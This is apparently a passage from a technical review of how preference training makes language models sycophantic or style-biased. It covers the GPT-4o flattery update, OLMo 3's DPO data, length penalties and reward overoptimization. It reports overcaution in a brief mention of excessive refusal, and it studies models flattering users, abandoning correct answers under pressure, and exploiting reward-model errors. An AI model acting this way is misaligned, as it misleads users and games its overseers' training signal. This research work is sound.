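Claude 2 showed some sycophancy before its reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't be the only source. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. Giving up an answer when the user objected was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but every checkpoint after that stage showed it. When the user's objection named a different answer, most of these later models abandoned confident answers as often as uncertain ones.

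### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that led it to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

According to OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers.

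A small change in the weights can have a large effect when two rewards favor opposite behavior. In an invented example, suppose the primary reward scores flattering answers 0.3 lower than other answers, and the reward from thumbs data scores them 0.2 higher. With both weights at 1, the combined gap is −0.1, and optimization at β = 0.05 would reduce flattering answers from a base rate of 20% to about 3%. If the primary reward's weight falls to a half, the gap becomes +0.05, and flattering answers would instead rise to about 40%. Developers could miss this danger if they examined each reward separately.

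OpenAI released the sycophantic update because automated evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, since flattery can make them like it.

OpenAI's account, often taken as the clearest real-world example of preference data making a model sycophantic, doesn't isolate bias in the thumbs ratings as the cause. OpenAI called it an early assessment, several things changed at once, and the account includes no results from training the same model without the thumbs data. Thumbs ratings also differ from preference labels because each user rates one answer without seeing an alternative. OpenAI's explanation is still plausible, and the company has evidence that outsiders lack.

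### Agreement from neutral data

A model can become more sycophantic even if its preference labels don't favor sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, a model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it admit its mistake. The 7-billion-parameter version switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterward.

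The developers labeled nearly half of the DPO data without a human or AI rater. They had Qwen3-32B write one answer to each prompt and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B write the other, and they always labeled the larger model's answer as preferred. Training on this part alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 0.6%.

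The swap shows that the labels controlled the outcome, but the labels did not favor agreement. An AI judge found that about 6% of preferred answers and 6% of rejected answers endorsed the user's view. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time. Only 11 of the dataset's 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in.

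The explanation lies in what DPO learns when each side of every pair comes from a different model. Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the model behind the preferred answers writes $y$, and $p_R(y)$ the same for the rejected ones. Given two answers, the probability that $y_1$ is the preferred one is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

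This is the Bradley-Terry model with $\log(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. The labels therefore reward anything the first model does more often than the second, whether or not anyone wanted it. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so a policy that learned to resemble Qwen3-32B and differ from Qwen3-0.6B would also give in more often.

Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates. Six other training methods that contrast preferred and rejected answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. Training only to imitate the preferred answers had less than half the effect, which fits the idea that the contrast matters.

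The formula can't fully explain these results, because the training data contained almost no conversations of the kind in the test. The log-odds of giving in rose by about 1.4 with the original labels and fell by about 3.1 with the swapped ones. The formula predicts equal and opposite changes, because swapping the labels reverses the sign of the ideal reward. The model had to generalize from ordinary answers to handling objections, and nobody has explained how it does this.

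Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 most suspicious pairs using a method that had worked on a different unwanted behavior, but sycophancy stayed the same. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so the cause seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

Other datasets may have a more concentrated signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) took 740,000 ordinary preference pairs and kept the 25,000 whose preferred answers became relatively more likely when a small model was instructed to be extremely sycophantic. DPO on those pairs increased sycophancy more than DPO on a random selection. Blank and colleagues obtained a similar result with data from the same source, but the method made almost no difference on the OLMo 3 pairs.

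The choice of teachers appears to matter more than the choice of pairs. Tülu 3, another open model, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO on answers from a mix of models, judged by GPT-4. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

These experiments cover models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one multiple-choice test. They also make the other cases in which agreement increased harder to interpret. An auditor who checked the OLMo 3 labels for a tilt toward agreement would have found none, and might have expected DPO to reduce agreement. Human labels could have the same hidden effect if raters usually prefer answers from the more capable of two models and that model is also the more sycophantic one. Blank and colleagues did not test human-labeled data.

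## What happens when one bias is corrected

A developer whose reward model favors long answers can subtract a penalty for every token. The policy then trains on

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\text{len}(y)$$

where $\alpha$ is the penalty per token. In the earlier bell-curve example, each token added 0.002 to the reward, and optimization at β = 0.1 lengthened the average answer by 72 tokens. A penalty of 0.002 would cancel that growth exactly, but a penalty of 0.003 would make answers 36 tokens shorter than the reference policy's.

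The right penalty is hard to choose in advance. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the relation between reward and length keeps changing during training because the policy's answers change.

Checking whether a penalty worked is also difficult, because an AI judge may itself favor long answers. *ODIN* therefore trained policies with many different settings, plotted each policy's judge score against the average length of its answers, and compared methods at equal lengths. In this comparison, a length penalty helped. Capping the reward could also help, because the policy gains nothing from raising its reward past the cap, but too low a cap kept the policy from learning.

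DPO can also include a length penalty, which Park and colleagues add to its loss. Lamparth and colleagues note that the ideal result is the same as subtracting a fixed amount per token from the implicit reward. Training on a fixed set of pairs may not reach that ideal.

### Separate scores for quality and style

*ODIN*'s main proposal changes the reward model itself. The final layer produces two numbers, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$, and training fits their sum to the preference labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss pulls the two scores apart:

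$$\big|\rho(r_Q, \text{len})\big| - \rho(r_L, \text{len})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch. The loss is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score follows length perfectly. If raters chose a long egg answer partly for its length, the length score can account for that part of the choice without the quality score reflecting it. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score alone.

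Using the quality score as the reward almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. With both PPO and the simpler algorithm ReMax, policies trained on this score did better at a given length than those trained on an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary runs could also use penalties and caps and had a larger tuning budget.

The method works less well when length is useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Bu and colleagues in which two-headed reward models predicted preferences less accurately overall. On prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

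Zhang and colleagues extended the method to formatting by replacing the token count with a count of bold words or list items. Bold text appears in fewer than 2% of answers in their data, so many batches contain none, which makes the correlation unstable or undefined. They fixed this by grouping together the pairs that contain formatting and skipping the second loss for batches that have none.

The table shows how often each reward model preferred the bold version of otherwise identical answers, and how accurately it ranked answers on RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues had removed the benchmark pairs in which only one answer was formatted.

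| Method | Bold version preferred | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Two heads | 56.0% | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Two heads, grouped batches | 54.5% | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

Grouped batches nearly eliminated the bias and barely reduced accuracy. Deleting every pair that contained bold text or a list also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the training data, and accuracy fell in all four categories.

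Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy against the corrected reward models, so their results don't show how much bold text such a policy would write. They also treat a 50% preference as ideal, which assumes that formatting never makes an answer better. That assumption is doubtful for lists, which people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study usually preferred.

### Fitting a curve to length

Zhao and colleagues found that reward rises steeply with length for short answers and then flattens, a pattern that a constant penalty per token can't match. Huang and colleagues (2025) instead fit a smooth curve of reward against answer length, then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's reward. This doesn't require retraining the reward model.

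Lamparth and colleagues tested this correction on five reward models. For each prompt, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked the best. Across all the answers to AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the reward model chooses only among answers to the same prompt, and there the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the five reward models switched from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones.

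A length correction fitted across different prompts can penalize longer answers to some of them. Suppose history essays are 1,000 tokens longer than answers about eggs and score 1 point higher, perhaps because the model writes better about history. A line fitted to both groups rises by about 0.001 per token. If each extra token adds only 0.0002 to an egg answer's score, subtracting the line penalizes longer egg answers by about 0.0008 per token. *ODIN* may have a similar weakness, since its batches also mix prompts.

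Correcting the bias had mostly small effects on quality. In a length-controlled comparison, the answers that the corrected reward models picked beat the uncorrected models' picks between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time. On school math problems, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, and no other model's changed by more than 0.6 percentage points.

Fein and colleagues' correction did better on the same test. It compares long and short answers to the same prompt, finds the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates them, and removes that direction. The correlation within AlpacaEval prompts moved toward zero for all five reward models, and for four of them, the answers picked after correction won more than half of the comparisons. Three of the researchers who ran the test had helped develop this method.

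### Adding counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the reward model with extra training data. They took pairs from the Skywork dataset in which neither answer had a given trait, such as jargon, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer so that it showed the trait strongly. The original preferred answer is still labeled as preferred in the new pair. Continued training on such pairs should keep the reward model from scoring a worse answer higher because it contains jargon.

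On average, disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Overall accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

These increases are overcorrections, since the reward models had not favored either trait more than people did. Every added pair puts the trait in the losing answer, so training can only lower the preference for it, even if it was not too high. A developer would need to compare the reward model's preferences with people's first, and add pairs only for the traits it favors more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only reward models, so the effect on a trained policy is again unknown.

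### The smallest sufficient penalty

Shapira and colleagues ask how small a penalty can be and still keep a trait from spreading. They consider every policy that shows the trait no more often than the reference policy does, and find the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training aims for. To get this policy, a developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every answer with the trait and then trains as usual. For a given prompt, the amount is

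$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among reference answers with and without the trait. Ordinary optimization multiplies the trait's odds by $m_1/m_0$, and a penalty of $\lambda$ divides them by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. The formula makes the two cancel. If the trait would not have spread anyway, the penalty is zero.

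When the trait adds the same amount $d$ to every answer, the formula reduces to $\lambda^* = d$. If confident answers about eggs score 0.20 higher than hedged ones, the penalty is 0.20 for any β.

When scores vary more, the penalty needed depends on β. In the earlier example with a few excellent hedged answers, the reward gap in favor of confidence was 0.98. The smallest sufficient penalty is 0.94 at β = 1, 0.79 at β = 0.5, and zero at β = 0.2, where optimization makes confident answers rarer even without a penalty. A developer who subtracted the whole gap of 0.98 at β = 0.2 would reduce confident answers from 14% to about 0.1%.

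The penalty is the same for every answer with the trait, so it doesn't change how those answers rank against one another. Training can still favor an accurate confident answer over an inaccurate confident one. But the penalty only holds the trait at its base rate, so it can't remove a habit that the reference policy already has. It also doesn't depend on why the trait scores well. Shapira and colleagues apply it to agreement only when the user's belief is false, since agreeing with a true belief isn't a fault. For lists or bold text, a developer would have to decide which prompts make the format unwanted.

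The method also needs a reliable detector of the trait. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement can be implicit, for example when an answer mentions only the facts that suit the user, and that a policy may learn to exploit a detector's mistakes. Even a small share of missed cases can undo the correction. Suppose a trait has a base rate of 20%, a reward gap of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.20, but before training the detector misses one in ten answers with the trait. The missed answers keep their full reward advantage, so the trait's rate after training is 29% at β = 0.1 and 61% at β = 0.05. At β = 0.05, the detector misses most of the answers with the trait.

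Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty. They note that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. It is still unknown whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the other benefits of training than a cruder one.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Correcting some biases can leave another one stronger. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the FsfairX reward model that its developers had retrained to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. The model's preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

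Lamparth and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a trained policy. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter chat model, against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Each run lasted 600 steps with β = 0.02. They did four runs with no length penalty, four in which they subtracted 4 units of reward per 100 tokens, and four in which they subtracted 8.

The policies were then tested on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, where they answered trivia questions in their own words and gave a probability that each answer was right.

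| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The larger penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. The chance that the model was more confident in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one also fell, from 72% to 65%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change, not ordinary training.

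Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias redirects optimization toward another. They suggest that a model hedges when it is unsure, that hedging adds words, and that reward models already score confident wording higher. A policy trained to be brief would therefore drop its hedges first. They did not directly test whether the policy came to rely more on confident wording for its reward.

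The shift may not require a reward model that likes confidence. By the covariance theorem, a length penalty makes rarer whatever tends to accompany length in the reference policy's answers. If rewards are linear and traits follow a joint bell curve, adding a penalty of $\alpha$ per token changes the average of any trait $g$ by

$$-\frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g, \text{len})}{\beta}$$

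compared with training without the penalty. The reward for $g$ itself doesn't appear. If hedged answers tend to be longer, a length penalty reduces hedging even when the reward model is indifferent to it.

Confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the length penalty did damage than that it replaced one stylistic bias with another. Trivia answers are usually only a few words long, so it isn't obvious why penalizing length would make them wrong. Lamparth and colleagues doubt that the penalized model refused to answer more often, but they did not measure refusals.

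The penalty of 8 was also larger than it needed to be. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and the penalty of 4 was enough to reverse that. The penalty of 8 made answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. With the penalty of 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were small enough to be due to chance.

### Why tests on fixed answers can miss the damage

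Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a benchmark of existing answers. Suppose two policies write longer answers about boiling eggs, one because it explains how altitude affects boiling and the other because it repeats itself. The same length penalty removes useful detail from the first policy's answers and padding from the second's. The corrected reward model gets the same benchmark score in both cases, because the benchmark contains neither policy's answers.

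Lamparth and colleagues turn this into a proof. They construct four reference policies and keep the reward model, the correction, the test answers and β the same. Every test on the fixed answers gives identical results, even a test that knows the true quality of each answer. Yet the four trained policies have different outcomes:

| True quality | No other unwanted trait changes | Another unwanted trait changes |
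|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

The proof doesn't apply when the test answers come from the reference policy and β is known. In that case, a developer can weight the answers by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

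Benchmarks on fixed answers are still informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which the rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The proof shows that such a benchmark can fail to detect a harmful correction, but not how often this happens.

Benchmarks that check only rankings don't detect changes in the scale of the scores. A correction that shrinks every difference in reward weakens optimization, so it may appear to have fixed a bias when it has only reduced how much optimization amplifies every trait.

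### What published methods measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. Five showed that the policy's true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the new best-of-64 tests. Another twelve reported that the policy improved but did not track enough other traits to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the policy became.

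The survey therefore found too little evidence to show that any method removed a bias cleanly. Most of the developers never made the necessary measurements, so the lack of evidence doesn't mean the methods failed.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short reinforcement learning run, then measuring true quality along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should repeat the test with two reference policies of different origins and report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction. If quality falls, they should also try weaker corrections. If a weaker one improves quality, the original was too strong, and if none does, the trait probably carried useful information. These measurements can rule out the substitution of one bias for another only among the traits the developer tracked.

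### How far the result generalizes

The evidence that a correction can cause substitution in a trained language model comes mainly from one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were only four runs per setting. With the larger penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 29% to 52%, entirely below the 53% to 58% for runs without a penalty. A real drop is therefore likely, but it could be slight or very large.

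The reward model in these runs had other biases for a policy to exploit. In a separate audit that Lamparth and colleagues describe, it favored 10 of 17 candidate features that an AI judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. The auditors caution that a policy may not learn every bias its reward model has.

Sycophancy is also associated with length, so it offers a useful check on the general claim. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. The length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy in the GRPO runs, although this association suggests it might increase it. Those runs used a different test, which measured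 whether the model abandoned a correct answer, and the starting model already did so 65% of the time.

The closest outside evidence is an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied a fixed length penalty to three larger models during PPO. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. Lamparth and colleagues count this as support, but Miao and colleagues showed the refusals only through examples and did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

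## Whether label quality or optimization strength matters more

Optimization raises the log-odds of a trait by $d/\beta$, so a developer can halve the rise by halving the reward gap $d$ or by doubling the KL penalty $\beta$. But doubling $\beta$ also halves the rise in the log-odds of a correct answer.

Suppose a correct egg answer scores $q$ higher than a wrong one, a bulleted answer scores $d$ higher than a plain one, and the two advantages simply add. If correctness and bullets are unrelated in the reference policy's answers, training raises their log-odds by $q/\beta$ and $d/\beta$. Dividing one by the other gives

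$$\frac{\text{rise in log-odds of bullets}}{\text{rise in log-odds of correctness}} = \frac{d}{q}$$

and β cancels. The labels set the ratio of style to quality in the reward, while optimization strength sets how far the policy moves.

### Careful and hurried raters

Two hypothetical groups of raters illustrate this. Careful raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 88% of the time ($q = 2$) and a bulleted answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time ($d = 0.2$). Hurried raters check less and rely more on appearance, so they choose the correct answer 73% of the time ($q = 1$) and the bulleted one 60% of the time ($d = 0.4$). The reference policy is correct half the time and uses bullets in 20% of its answers.

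| Correct answers after training | Bullets, careful raters | Bullets, hurried raters |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 22% (β = 2) | 27% (β = 1) |
| 88% | 23% (β = 1) | 36% (β = 0.5) |
| 98% | 27% (β = 0.5) | 55% (β = 0.25) |
| 99.97% | 36% (β = 0.25) | 86% (β = 0.125) |

The hurried raters' policy can be as accurate as the careful raters' policy if its β is half as large, but it will then use more bullets. A developer who wants bullets in no more than 27% of answers gets 98% accuracy with the careful raters' labels and 73% with the hurried raters' labels.

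Optimization strength matters most near the bottom of the table. As accuracy rises from 98% to 99.97%, the hurried raters' policy goes from 55% bullets to 86%. A developer who stopped at 98% would lose less than two percentage points of accuracy and avoid much of the change in style.

### What random errors do

"Better labels" can mean labels with fewer random errors or labels with less of a shared lean, and these have different effects. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a 70% preference becomes

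$$0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 62\%$$

and a 55% preference becomes 53%. The reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.49 in the first case and from 0.20 to 0.12 in the second, a drop of about 40% in both. Random flips therefore act much like a higher β, weakening the preferences for quality and style together. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports this shrinkage in trained reward models. As the share of flipped labels rose, the predicted probability that the preferred answer would win moved toward 50%.

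Random labeling errors shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. A 95% preference for correct answers becomes 77%, which cuts its gap from 2.94 to 1.21. If the preference for bullets starts at 55%, the ratio of quality to style falls from about 15 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Random errors can make the ratio somewhat worse, though much less than a bias shared by labelers would.

Removing random label errors without changing β can also increase the use of bullets. With a base rate of 20% and β = 0.1, the trained rate is 45% if a fifth of the labels are flipped and 65% if none are. A developer who removes these errors would have to raise β to keep bullets from becoming more common.

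### Changing the labels and changing the penalty

In their PPO experiments, Singhal and colleagues weakened optimization by raising β from 0.04 to 0.12 (higher values interfered with convergence). They also changed the labels by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. In another experiment, they added mismatched pairs, in which a rejected answer to one prompt counts as better than a preferred answer to a different prompt.

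The table shows average length in tokens and how often simulated annotators preferred the policy's answers to those of standard PPO.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| KL penalty tripled | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Labels balanced by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

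Tripling the penalty β was effective at limiting length growth only on WebGPT, and it lowered the win rate on all three datasets. The formula for length predicts that growth would fall to a third. On WebGPT it fell further, from 130 tokens to 20, but on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. The Stack Exchange result is hard to interpret because answers were near the length limit.

Balancing the labels worked best on Stack Exchange, where answers became 109 tokens shorter than under standard PPO and won 57% of comparisons. This result is more impressive if the simulated annotators favored length. On RLCD, balancing shortened answers by 12 tokens, but they won only 44% of comparisons. On WebGPT, balancing produced a reward model that was right 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, and Singhal and colleagues report no policy trained on it.

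This comparison is an imperfect test of better labels against weaker optimization, because balancing discards data and does not make the remaining judgments more careful. WebGPT had only 19,600 pairs before balancing, so a shortage of data may explain part of the failure there.

The WebGPT results also give some support to changing the optimization. Singhal and colleagues rescaled the reward by its running mean and standard deviation, which changes its size relative to the KL penalty. The resulting answers averaged 128 tokens and won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO, about as good a result as adding mismatched pairs. But rescaling lowered the win rate to 46% on Stack Exchange and 41% on RLCD.

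If β changes only how far the policy moves, the share of the reward gain that comes from length should stay about the same when β triples. That share barely changed on Stack Exchange, rose somewhat on RLCD and fell more clearly on WebGPT, though length still accounted for most of the gain on RLCD and WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues conclude that the share stays consistent across their changes to PPO, which is roughly right for Stack Exchange and RLCD but less so for WebGPT.

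### Overoptimization with error-free labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of optimization strength in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a policy against each, and scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

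The learned reward kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With $s$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score fits

$$s\,(a - b\,s) \quad \text{for best-of-}n, \qquad s\,(a - b \log s) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. By these formulas, best-of-n has lost its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about seven times. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

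Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference policy than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly the two methods optimize. They looked more alike at equal learned reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. More labels also helped once there were more than about 2,000. One pass over four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, while four passes over the same data did not improve it. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, and its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

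The KL penalty worked like early stopping. Policies trained with different penalties had about the same gold score at a given KL divergence, although a penalty raised the learned reward. In this experiment, a better reward model raised the gold score at a given divergence, while a stronger penalty only stopped the policy at a lower divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

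"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a gold reward model to label its training preferences, so the labels contained no errors by that model's standard. Overoptimization still occurred, which shows that perfect labels don't prevent it if the trained reward model generalizes badly. But the experiment can't show the effect of a stylistic bias in the labels. If the gold model gives higher scores to answers with bullets, a policy that adds bullets gets a higher gold score. The paper gives this as its main limitation, since real labelers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

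Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes a similar test by Anthropic with the same limitation. Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one and scored it with both. A gap between the two scores reveals errors specific to one reward model, but would not reveal a preference for bullet points present in both halves of the data.

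### How far to optimize with a given amount of data

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how far a policy should move given the number of labels. In its theoretical model, the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the bound stops rising, and further optimization only adds to the risk of exploiting errors.

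If a thousand comparisons are relevant to a prompt ($pM = 1{,}000$), the bound stops rising at 7.6 nats. With a million, it stops at 14.5. For bell-curve scores with a standard deviation of 1, the ideal policy reaches those distances at β of about 0.26 and 0.19. At β = 0.1 it would be 50 nats away. These numbers are rough because $p$ is hard to measure, but they suggest that a thousandfold increase in data justifies only a modest increase in optimization strength.

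Random label errors don't change the form of the law, only the constant in the guaranteed gain. The paper tested the law with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the law fit well with and without noise. As in the 2022 experiments, any stylistic preference of the large model counts as true quality.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a softened version of best-of-n that doesn't always return the top-scoring answer. It finds that always returning the top-scoring answer is best if the reward model is perfect. If the reward model has errors, an intermediate optimization strength balances the gain in reward against the damage from those errors.

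### Noisy labels with different KL penalties

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) varied both label errors and the KL penalty in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and continue dialogues, with an 11-billion-parameter reward model providing the correct labels. They corrupted these labels by flipping them at random, making close pairs especially uncertain, or adding random error to the scores.

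When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each 10-point increase in the error rate lowered the policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the policy still beat its starting version more than half the time. The type of error made no significant difference.

A stronger KL penalty generally failed to offset the damage and sometimes made it worse. The ratio argument predicts this for random errors, because they have already weakened the signal about quality and a higher β weakens its effect further. Discarding pairs with low-confidence labels worked better for some kinds of error.

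*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion for GRPO on reasoning problems. It derives the largest share of wrong labels at which a model still learns to answer correctly. When the pull toward the reference policy works against learning, strengthening that pull with a higher β lowers this share. In an experiment with half the labels wrong, a 4-billion-parameter model became more likely early in training to answer correctly, even on the mislabeled problems.

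Other studies vary in how much harm they find from random errors:

- In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of labels gave DPO win rates of 83.0%, 81.5% and 79.6%, against 47.7% before preference training.
- Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on the Skywork data. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 83.9% with the original labels to 69.4% with 20% flipped and 60.6% with 40% flipped.
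- *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that 15% label noise lowered the gold score under every training algorithm it tested.

Training can partly correct for random label errors without relabeling. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flipped 40% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a loss designed for noisy labels. With GPT-5 as the judge, the trained model beat its starting version in 71% of comparisons, while a model trained with ordinary DPO did so in 62%. When three human annotators judged a sample of 100 prompts, the win rates were 67.6% and 62.6%.

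None of these studies varied the stylistic bias in the labels and the KL penalty independently and then measured the style of the resulting policy. They provide a lot of evidence about how labels and optimization affect quality, but only the theory and Singhal and colleagues' interventions directly address style.

### When cleaning labels may strengthen a bias

Some methods identify bad labels by checking where they conflict with a reward model's scores. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that a model marked as wrong, about 25% of Anthropic's dialogue data and 20% of a summarization dataset. On both datasets, DPO after the flips beat the starting model by a larger margin than DPO on the original labels.

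Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained a reward model on only the half of the dialogue data that was easiest to fit. The resulting policy won 40.7% and lost 21.6% of comparisons on helpfulness, with the rest tied. The policy from a reward model trained on all the data won 32.0% and lost 25.0%. Discarding half the labels therefore seems to have produced a better policy.

These methods assume that a label is probably wrong if it contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data. That works for random mistakes, but a shared preference for length is part of the pattern. Singhal and colleagues found that when reward models were confident about a pair, they usually favored the longer answer. A filter that keeps the easy pairs could therefore keep the most length-biased ones. Neither study tested for this. The gains in helpfulness were also measured using comparisons by GPT-4, which may itself favor longer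 answers.

### Whether accurate reward models produce better policies

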